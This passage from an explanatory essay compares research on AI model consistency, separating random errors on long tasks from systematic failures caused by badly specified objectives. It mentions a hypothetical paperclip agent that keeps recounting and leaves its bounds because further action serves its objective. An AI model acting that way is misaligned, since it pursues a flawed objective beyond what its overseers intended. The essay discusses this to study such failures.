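Mazeika and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers before fitting a utility function. This removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model can therefore have a stable average ranking of outcomes while its individual attempts vary a good deal.

The tasks also differed in length. Choosing between two outcomes takes one short answer, whereas fixing a program may take hundreds of steps. As in the earlier 20-step proof, small chances of error add up, so a model can be very reliable on single choices and still fail most long tasks. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do much better, so a more capable model can behave consistently over longer tasks, though some of its remaining failures may still be unsystematic.

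Endless recounting would be a systematic failure, because the agent would be doing what its objective rewards. Tests with known right answers are poorly suited to finding such failures. Hägele and colleagues recognise this limit and warn that errors caused by a badly specified objective could dominate as other errors shrink.

An agent may leave its bounds through random errors or because further action still serves its objective, and these problems need different remedies. In one of Hägele's tests, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging the decisions of many copies could stop a single copy from overeating by accident, but it wouldn't stop the paperclip agent, because every copy would choose to count again.
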